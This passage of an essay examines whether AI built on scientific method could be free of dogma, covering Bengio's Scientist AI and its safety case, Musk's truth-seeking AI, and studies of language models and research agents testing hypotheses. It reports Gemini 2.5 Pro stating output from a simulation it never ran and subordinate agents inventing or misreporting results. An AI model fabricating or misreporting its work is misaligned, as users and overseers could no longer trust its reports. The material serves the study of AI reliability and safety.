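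The first kind of evidence would be the most informative, but nobody has enough of it yet. Tyner and colleagues found no significant change in the replication rate between papers from 2009 and papers from 2018, but most of the reforms came too late to affect many of those papers. The Center for Open Science suggests that more recent work may do better, because journals have since become stricter about sharing data. Researchers could test this by sampling papers published in the same journals after 2018 and repeating the studies in the same way. If about half again failed to replicate, it would be hard to argue that psychologists and their colleagues had corrected the problem when they discovered it.

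## What an AI built on scientific method would take for granted

Careers, loyalties and the habits of journals all slow the correction of errors in science. Some people therefore hope that a machine, which has no career to protect, could follow scientific method more faithfully than scientists do. Their hope rests on an argument like this one:

1. Science has no dogmas, because it corrects its own errors.
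2. People can build an AI that follows scientific method.
3. Such an AI would have no dogmas either, so people could trust it to follow the evidence.

The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, comes closest to defending it. When he launched the non-profit LawZero in June 2025, he said one could imagine "pure knowledge machines – like a scientist who knows a lot of stuff" (quoted in TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*). In LawZero's July 2026 press release, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*, he described "a system that mechanically applies the scientific method for hypothesizing and predicting". Elon Musk has defended a different version since 2023.

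Bengio trusts the machine mainly because it would have no goals. That reason could hold even if science had a few dogmas, and he does not claim that science is free of them.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI in February 2025. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes it most fully. The central part of Scientist AI is the Predictor, a program that takes a statement and returns the probability that the statement is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, someone enters "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the Predictor returns 0.05.

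The right answer, for the designers, is the one that Bayes's rule gives. If y is the statement, x is any background the user supplies and D is the training data, the Predictor should approximate

P(y | x, D)

The prior and the data fix this number, though no computer could calculate it exactly.

Ordinary language models learn by predicting the next word of human writing, so they may also pick up human aims, such as self-preservation. To avoid this, the designers would label measurements, the results of computations and proven theorems in the training data as facts, and record everything else as a report that someone said something, with its source and date. If the Flat Earth Society wrote on its website that the earth is accelerating upwards at 9.8 metres per second squared, the data would record only that the society wrote this. In training, the Predictor must also estimate whether the claim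 is true, because its truth is one possible explanation of why someone made it.

The designers also want to stop the Predictor from making its predictions come true. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who predicts that his own team will lose the World Cup and then throws the game. Training would therefore score the Predictor only against a fixed set of data, and never reward it for anything that happened after people used its answers.

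Separate code, which people can inspect, decides whether to release an answer. Suppose someone asks whether a certain procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The code gets the Predictor's answer, then asks how likely harm would be if it released that answer and if it did not. In LawZero's example, the risk after release is 30 per cent, so the user gets no prediction. If the risk without an answer were 1 per cent, releasing it would multiply the odds of harm by

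(0.30 / 0.70) / (0.01 / 0.99) ≈ 42

The code withholds any answer for which the logarithm of this figure reaches a chosen limit.

Most of this is still a plan. Bengio and colleagues specify what sorting the data must achieve, but give no finished algorithm for it. However, LawZero (2026) announced in July that Nvidia had donated computing resources for training the main components, and BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports new funding from the two governments, in Canadian dollars.

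### The safety case

Even if the ideal Predictor has no goals, training might produce a faulty one that behaves as if it had some. Bengio and colleagues argue that this is unlikely. They consider harms that would require many coordinated mistakes, such as a gradual seizure of power, and call a Predictor dangerous if it would raise the odds of such a harm by more than a set amount despite the check on its answers. Their theorem states that, at any point in training,

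chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

They define R by grouping randomly initialised Predictors according to how far their answers are from the ideal ones. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the most that training could multiply that share by. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that a trained Predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a million.

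The theorem itself takes only a few lines to prove, so the case depends on whether R and C are small. For C, the authors argue that training never rewards harmful consequences and so has no reason to favour dangerous Predictors. For R, they imagine a Predictor that checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 users, it might have to pass 100 harmful replies to each. If one Predictor in 100 made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be

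0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰

But mistakes often have a common cause. A Predictor that had never learned that flattery can harm a vulnerable person might pass all 10,000 replies for that reason. If one Predictor in 100 had this gap, R would be at least one in 100. The authors call their figure an illustration and do not assume independence in the theorem. They also accept that nobody has shown that R is small for any specific harm. Testers could refute the claim by finding many dangerous Predictors in one group, but failing to find any would not prove it.

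Checking each answer separately can also miss risks that build up across many answers. A thousand answers that each raised the odds of a disaster by 1 per cent could together multiply them by 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. Bengio and colleagues must therefore also assume that even an ideal Predictor's answers would not add up to an unacceptable risk. They leave out honest mistakes caused by too little data, and deliberate misuse.

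### What the Predictor has to assume

The Predictor estimates how probable other things are given that its data are true, so anything entered in the data as fact gets a probability of 1, and no later evidence can lower it. The designers reduce this danger by counting very little as fact. Even a claim in a scientific paper would normally be entered as a report. The data would record that Millikan published a certain value for the electron's charge, and the Predictor could still give a low probability to that value being right.

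Their examples are less strict than their rule. Bengio and colleagues list "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a verified fact, although it is a theory that astronomers debated for generations. LawZero lists the average temperature in Zagreb in 2024, which someone has to calculate from many readings after deciding how to handle faulty thermometers. Both statements are safe enough, but a team building such a system in 1955 might have felt just as sure of mirror symmetry. If they had entered it as a fact, Wu's experiment could not have changed the Predictor's answer. Bengio and colleagues expect occasional errors of this kind, and recommend checks on the data and extra caution where safety is at stake.

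The prior raises the same problems as Solomonoff's. In Bengio's talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, the prior is "fairly uninformed" and flat, while the paper suggests one that favours short descriptions. A flat prior kept Ada from learning anything, and a preference for short descriptions depends on the choice of language. The paper does require every causal model that the system can express to have a prior above zero, so none of these models is excluded in advance.

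Bengio and colleagues also assume that at least one of these models is correct. In support, they cite the Church–Turing thesis, that a computer program can carry out any step-by-step calculation. The thesis is a good reason to think that programs can express every scientific theory so far, but it does not follow that nature behaves like a program.

Another assumption is that the Predictor's statements mean what people take them to mean. People give it the sentence "this drug is safe", but nothing guarantees that its estimates will track safety. They might instead track whether regulators have called the drug safe, which would fit nearly all the records but fail in a case like thalidomide, a sedative that doctors prescribed in the late 1950s before they knew it caused birth defects. When asked which part of the project might prove hardest, Bengio named this kind of drift in meaning, which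 he said he could not completely rule out. He answers that a sentence has to fit its translations, its contradictions and the relevant measurements all at once, and that a hidden meaning would explain these less simply. He and his colleagues treat this as a claim that engineers should test.

Bengio and colleagues state the uniformity principle almost word for word. They require every future event in the model to share its causal mechanism with some past event, and explain that this formalises the assumption that causal laws do not change over time. New data can change which mechanism the Predictor favours but not this requirement, so the requirement is a postulate in Russell's sense.

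As written, the requirement may even be too weak. A mechanism is a rule that takes some causes as inputs and gives an effect. A rule that took the date as an input could give bismuth a melting point of 271 °C until midnight and a different one afterwards, and it would still be one rule. To exclude it, the designers have to deny that the date can be a cause, or rely on a prior that gives such rules little weight. Choosing that prior raises Goodman's puzzle again.

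Finally, the designers assume that training will bring the Predictor close to the probabilities they intend. They can then show that, on the questions people are likely to ask, it will rarely be overconfident, for example by giving a statement a probability above 95 per cent when the ideal figure is below 90. They accept that it may still be overconfident about unusual questions, and compare this to a well-established theory failing under untested conditions. Where the error may be large, they want the system to leave wide margins or give no answer. But these precautions only bring the answers closer to the ideal ones, which may themselves be wrong if the data are poor or no model in the system is correct.

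### Who can change the assumptions

Having assumptions is different from having dogmas. A physicist who assumes that α is constant while designing an experiment to check it is not being dogmatic about α. If making assumptions were enough to make someone dogmatic, everyone would be dogmatic about something at every moment, and the word would no longer distinguish Cíntora's creationist from Einstein.

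However, the Predictor cannot revise its most basic assumptions. If someone asked it whether the laws of nature will still hold next year, its answer would depend on a prior and a requirement that its designers had already chosen. It also learns from a fixed set of data. If people later make important observations, the designers can add them to the data and train a new Predictor. In the paper's formal scheme, the new set includes everything in the old one, so somebody would have to go outside the scheme to delete a false fact.

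The designers of Scientist AI have a good reason for this arrangement. If the Predictor's answers could influence its own training, it might learn to give answers that changed the training in its favour. Bartley thought that a rational person should hold even her standards of criticism open to criticism. The designers reserve the job of criticising the system's standards for themselves, and their safety case partly depends on this.

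Whether the system has dogmas therefore depends on the people who run it. They handle some of their assumptions well, naming a discovery that would count against a small R and suggesting paraphrases, translations and contradictions as tests of the Predictor's grasp of meaning. They have named nothing that would lead them to give up the constancy of causal laws, but neither has anyone else. They have also listed and numbered their assumptions, which few laboratories do, so critics know exactly what to challenge.

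The argument for a science-based AI also fails at its second step, at least for this design. LawZero denies that the Predictor is a scientist and compares it to a network of theories that people can question. Bengio describes it as a theorist who plans no experiments. But in Mayo's account, scientists correct errors by designing tests that would probably expose them. A theory does not design such tests, however accurately it predicts. The authors allow that other parts of the system could propose experiments, but they leave the safety of such a system to future work.

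### Musk's truth-seeking AI

Musk made a stronger claim for inquiry than Bengio does. In a television interview in April 2023, he said he would start "a maximum truth-seeking AI that tries to understand the nature of the universe". He thought this might be the best path to safety, because an AI that cared about understanding the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humans, who are an interesting part of it. In July he announced xAI, a company whose stated goal was to understand the true nature of the universe.

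The American blogger Scott Alexander replied that month that scientists' curiosity about fruit flies seldom turns out well for the flies. Curiosity gives a researcher a reason to keep its subjects available for study, but people can study animals in cages. An AI might also learn all it wanted to know from a few of us.

xAI has had trouble with the narrower aim of telling the truth. In July 2025 its chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler in public posts. The company apologised and blamed instructions that had led Grok to echo the posts it was answering. That month, users also noticed that a new version sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering questions on controversial subjects, and xAI changed its instructions again. These failures do not show that the aim is bad, since any company may fall short of its aims.

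Musk's plan for the training data raises a more basic problem. In June 2025 he wrote that Grok would rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding what was missing and deleting errors, and that xAI would then train on the result. The American psychologist Gary Marcus compared this to Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Bengio's designers would keep a claim they thought mistaken in the data as a record that somebody made it, so a later Predictor could find that the claim was right after all. If Grok deletes a claim that was right, nobody can discover the mistake from the new data. Musk's plan is therefore much more likely than Bengio's to turn its designers' opinions into dogmas.

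### From probabilities to decisions

Hume also remarked in the *Treatise* that writers on morals pass from what is to what ought to be without explaining how one follows from the other. Musk's argument makes a similar jump, from wanting to understand people to wanting them to survive. Bengio accepts the gap and takes it into account in his design. According to its website, LawZero's design principle is that scientific theories describe what is and do not prescribe what ought to be. In its article on the Predictor, LawZero says that the training produces neither a sycophant nor a schemer, but not "a saint" either, because the Predictor can estimate whether an action would break a moral principle without caring about the principle.

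People must therefore decide what counts as harm and how much risk to accept. In *AI Safety* (2026), for example, an AI agent proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor forecasts the consequences, and a separate layer compares them with limits people have set in advance. Bengio thinks society should decide what is right and wrong, preferably through democracy. He and his colleagues admit that defining harm well enough to withstand a powerful optimiser would arguably solve the whole problem of aligning AI with human aims. They think an imperfect definition is good enough for their purposes, because it affects only the check on answers and never the training target.

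Moral claims enter the data as reports, for example that a certain person said torture is wrong. Philosophers who disagree about whether moral claims can be true can still agree that the person said it. But the paper offers no guarantee that the Predictor would arrive at moral truth, if there is any.

The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a similar division of labour in 1956, in reply to a fellow American, Richard Rudner. Rudner had argued in 1953 that scientists have to make value judgements, because how much evidence they need before accepting a hypothesis depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, they should demand more evidence that a food additive is harmless than that a belt buckle is sound. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses at all. They can report the probabilities and let other people decide, which is roughly what the Predictor would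 do.

Rudner foresaw this answer and objected that reporting a probability means accepting that it is correct. The objection applies quite well to Scientist AI. Before the Predictor can calculate anything, somebody has to accept some measurements as facts, and how careful they should be depends on what the system is for. A reading good enough for a weather forecast may not be good enough for a decision about a toxin. Leaving decisions to people removes most value judgements from the Predictor's answers, but not those made in accepting its data.

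### One machine or many scientists

The argument also assumes that science is reliable because of a method that one machine could follow. In *AI for Science Needs Scientific Alignment*, Thais, Trotta and colleagues (2026) instead attribute its reliability to social processes such as criticism, peer review, replication and the accountability of scientists. They cite the philosopher Michael Strevens, who argues that scientific institutions produce knowledge even from flawed and biased people by requiring evidence to settle disputes. Unlike a scientist, who may lose her career for inventing data, an AI system loses nothing by doing so.

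Thais and colleagues add that even an oracle whose predictions were always correct would not be doing science, because scientists want to understand why things happen. Their example is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes proteins fold into but does not explain how they fold. This is a fair point about the aims of science, but it has little to do with trust. Someone who wants to know whether a drug is safe can rely on a correct oracle without understanding it. Scientist AI is also meant to give explanations with its probabilities, in sentences people can read.

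The social argument is stronger where it concerns independent checks. Physicists found Millikan's error because X-ray measurements did not depend on the viscosity of air. If ten laboratories asked the same Predictor, they would share its prior, its list of facts and any drift in its meanings, so their agreement would be little more evidence than a single answer. Designers could recreate part of what a scientific community does by building several Predictors with different priors and data and comparing them, though Bengio and colleagues have not yet worked out whether their safety case would hold for several Predictors that interact.

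Psychologists kept citing findings that had failed to replicate, so human communities do not set a high standard. AI may be making matters worse, since Thais and colleagues report an analysis that found more than 100 invented references in 51 papers accepted by a leading AI conference in 2025. A Predictor whose data recorded every retraction and failed replication might be better than many journal readers at judging which findings to trust. If so, its own record of predictions would give people a reason to trust it on those questions. The past success of science cannot supply that reason, because it came from many people with different assumptions who could check one another.

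## How AI systems respond to evidence against their hypotheses

Scientist AI has no record of predictions yet, because most of it is still a plan. The AI systems that now help with research are language models, and researchers have begun to test how they respond to evidence against their hypotheses. Some tests use a puzzle that psychologists first gave to people.

### Wason's 2-4-6 problem

In 1960 the British psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule. He asked them to discover the rule by proposing other sets of three numbers, and told them whether each one fitted.

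Suppose someone trying to work out Wason's rule for sets of three numbers guesses "even numbers going up by two". She tries 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, and hears "yes" both times. But the rule is any three numbers in increasing order, so she will hear "yes" for every set that fits her guess. To find her mistake, she has to try a set that her guess rules out, such as 1, 2, 3. In Mayo's terms, 8, 10, 12 is not a severe test, because she would hear "yes" whether her guess was right or too narrow.

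Psychologists call the habit of testing a guess with examples that fit it confirmation bias, though it is not always a mistake. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987 that such a test can expose an error if the guess is too broad. For example, if someone guesses that the rule is "even numbers going up by two", but the numbers must also all be below 20, the answer to 20, 22, 24 would be "no".

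Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave similar puzzles to 11 language models. They counted three models twice because these can run with or without a "thinking" mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Each model played 80 games of up to 45 turns. The opening numbers always fitted several rules. For example, in −9, 55, −71, all the numbers are odd and the middle one is the largest.

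In some games, the researchers added an instruction that psychologists have used to help people with Wason's problem. It told the model to pick one property of its last set and propose a set that was opposite in that respect. These are the results for four of the models:

| Model | Rule found, usual instructions | Rule found, "opposites" instruction | Disconfirming tests per confirming test, usual instructions | The same, "opposites" instruction |
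|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no thinking mode | 11% | 16% | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 21% | 36% | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 41% | 61% | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | 73% | 78% | 0.66 | 0.75 |

With the usual instructions, all 11 models proposed more sets that fitted their guess than sets that didn't. Among Wason's 29 human participants, the six whose first answer was right had tried 1.79 disconfirming sets for each confirming one, while the others had tried 0.24. Twenty-one of the 29 (72 per cent) eventually found the rule, almost the same rate as Gemini 2.5 Pro. The comparison is loose because the models faced different rules and had 45 turns, while Wason gave people 45 minutes.

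For the six models that used a thinking mode, the "opposites" instruction and another like it raised the average success rate from 42 to 56 per cent. Training could also change the habit. Jhaveri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on games it had played under the "opposites" instruction, and it then found more rules without the instruction. It also did better at a different puzzle, working out which objects switch on a machine, although there the instruction itself helped more than the training did.

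Thinking mode alone did not make the models look for counterexamples. It raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 33 to 41 per cent, but the model's ratio of disconfirming to confirming tests fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

### When the guess is about the wrong thing

Some newer models do look for counterexamples. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaces Wason's numbers with words, partly because language models have probably read about the original problem. A game might begin with a bat, a seabird and a tarsier, which suggest "vertebrates" when the rule is "animals". As in Wason's problem, the first guess tends to be too narrow, so the player has to test something outside it, such as three insects.

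Twelve models played 100 games each. GPT-5.2-Chat did best, finding the rule in 75 per cent of its games. Only 27 per cent of its tests fitted its current guess, or roughly 2.7 disconfirming tests for each confirming one, a higher ratio than Wason's most successful participants managed on their own problem. Among the models without a reasoning mode, 66 to 82 per cent of tests fitted the guess, and the best of them found the rule in 41 per cent of games. But reasoning did not help the smallest models much, and GPT-5-Nano found the rule in only 12 per cent.

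To find the rule, a player must look for counterexamples and also have an inductive bias that suits the puzzle. In 92 per cent of the games GPT-5.2-Chat lost, it had at some point guessed a rule about the words themselves, such as that they all began with the same letter. Such a guess can fit the examples as well as "animals" does, just as "grue" fits the emeralds. A player who keeps testing guesses of this kind may refute one after another without getting any closer to the rule.

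### Changing a probability by the right amount

In Wason's problem a single answer can refute a guess, but scientific evidence usually only makes a hypothesis more or less probable. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested whether language models change their probabilities as Bayes' rule requires. The test used invented worlds with eight kinds of protein and six possible experiments. The model received the prior probability of each protein and a full description of how the experiments worked. It then chose experiments, saw the results and stated a new probability for each protein. A program that applied Bayes' rule did the same task for comparison.

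Five open models, which anyone can download, did badly when they had to answer immediately. By the end, the probability they gave to the correct protein was on average at least 30 percentage points lower than the program's. Three of them also had a reasoning mode, and their answers were almost exactly right when they used it. Gemma 4 31B matched the program throughout. Most of the remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes.

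A harder version had no exact formula, so the probabilities had to come from a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified this but could not run code, so it either made crude approximations or reported the output of a simulation it had never run. Once Filbry and colleagues gave it access to Python, it wrote a working simulation and did as well as the program.

These results show that a model can update correctly when given the prior and the possible hypotheses, but not where a good prior would come from. Filbry and colleagues also found that a model may not have one stable set of probabilities to update. They asked three models related questions about future events to see whether the answers contradicted each other, as they would if a model rated a film more likely to score at least 95 per cent with critics than at least 90 per cent. When the related questions came in separate conversations, the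 answers broke the rules of probability more than half the time in almost every comparison. Within one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers did so in three of the 30 cases and Gemma 4 31B's in one.

A scientist who gave a theory a probability of 0.7 on Monday and 0.4 on Tuesday, with no new evidence in between, would have a similar problem. Filbry and colleagues suggest keeping a written record of the probabilities, which the model can update and people can inspect.

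### Agents in simulated laboratories

Research agents are language models that can use tools and carry out many steps without help. For *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight areas of science. In one task, the agent had to identify the metal ions in a simulated solution by adding reagents, heating it and so on, with only a limited amount to use up. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS-120B.

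The researchers took a sample of the transcripts and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 mark each hypothesis, test, piece of evidence and change of belief, along with the connections between them. They reported these patterns:

- In 68 per cent of transcripts, the agent obtained a result and went on without using it.
- In 53 per cent, it stated a hypothesis and never tested it. The figure was 63 per cent for tasks that depended on forming hypotheses.
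- In 26 per cent, it changed its mind because a result had refuted something it believed.

The last figure overstates the problem, because some of the tasks mostly required following a procedure, and an agent whose first hypothesis is correct has no reason to abandon it. The first figure is harder to explain this way, since it was still 60 per cent for the tasks that depended on hypotheses. One of the tested models did the marking, which could have biased the results, but human experts agreed with it about 96 per cent of the time on 25 transcripts. There are no comparable figures for human scientists, though they also set aside awkward results, as Einstein seems to have done when his 1913 theory gave the wrong figure for Mercury's orbit.

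Better instructions may help less here than they did with Wason's problem. Ríos-García and colleagues gave agents the opening steps of a successful attempt at the same task. This helped with routine procedures, but on tasks that depended on hypotheses, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution. The choice of model mattered far more than the software that connected it to its tools.

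### Two attempts at original research

More capable models have since attempted original research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents using Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model access, and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as if for a leading conference. They scored one 2 and the other 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

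One AI agent worked on how to detect when a program that makes predictions from tables of data is given data unlike those it learned from. The agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the kind it had sought could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this a huge leap from a few unsuccessful attempts.

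This agent gave up its hypotheses too easily, which is almost the opposite of the mistake Wason studied. Its tests were so small that they might have missed a real effect, so finding nothing was only weak evidence against the hypotheses. The agent then treated it as strong support for a general negative claim. Popper wanted scientists to defend their theories with some determination so that they wouldn't give them up too easily.

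Kirgis and colleagues found no sign in the records that either agent had selected or manipulated its results to get a better finding. Before the experiment, 7 of the 11 collaborators who answered the question had predicted that an agent would do this. Both agents started with attractive claims and abandoned them when the results were negative. One ran a comparison that overturned the main claim of its paper. Subordinate agents invented or misreported results five times, but the agent in charge, which had been told to check their work, caught every case.

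The agents corrected details more readily than plans. Automated reviewers kept rejecting the drafts, often for reasons that human experts later gave too. The agents responded by adding qualifications and more tests, but neither started again, even though they had used less than half of their model budget. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, the new agent used more realistic data and reported a negative result honestly, but its tests were still too small and it contributed nothing new.

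Two projects are too few to show how often agents fail this way. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They have published the reviews, and the records for one project, so that others can judge.

### Whether the conclusions depend on the evidence

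Gemini 2.5 Pro's invented simulation clearly imitated scientific writing, since the model reported a result without running an experiment. A reader could not have detected this from the style, and a correct final answer would not have ruled out fabrication, because a model can guess correctly. Even a transcript of every step is not conclusive. Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, note that language models sometimes reach correct answers through incorrect reasoning.

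A better test is to change the evidence and see whether the conclusion changes. Researchers could give an agent the same chemistry task many times, with silver in the solution for half the runs and lead for the other half. In a second set of runs, they could keep the metal the same and change only the wording of the task. If the agent's conclusion changes in 90 per cent of pairs of runs when the metal differs, but in only 5 per cent when the wording differs, its conclusions depend mostly on the evidence. If both figures are 40 per cent, the experiments make no difference to its conclusions, even if its reports look scientific.

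In the protein experiment, each of the eight proteins was the correct answer once in every invented world, so a model that ignored the results would have given the correct protein an average probability of one in eight. The models that came close to Bayes' rule must therefore have been using the results.

This measurement covers only evidence the system already has. To find out whether it looks for evidence that could prove it wrong, researchers still need puzzles like Wason's, or projects like those of Kirgis and colleagues in which the agent chooses its own tests.

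### Systems with other designs

These results are all from language models, most of which are no longer the newest. Kirgis and colleagues could not properly test Anthropic's Fable 5 because the company had deliberately limited the model's ability to do AI research. Newer models have done better at seeking counterexamples and updating probabilities, but there is too little evidence on open-ended research to show a trend.

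The results are less informative about systems built in other ways. Bengio's Predictor is not meant to choose experiments, so the studies of how agents choose tests hardly apply to it. The contradictions between separate conversations are more relevant, since the Predictor is supposed to approximate one consistent set of probabilities. Its builders could use the same questions to check whether its probabilities are consistent.

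Cornelio and colleagues describe AI-Descartes, a program that finds formulas that fit the data and then uses a theorem prover to check whether they follow from an accepted theory. The program can't report a check it hasn't run, but the result is only as reliable as the theory. A program that accepted only formulas that follow from Newton's laws would reject Einstein's correct formula for the orbit of Mercury.
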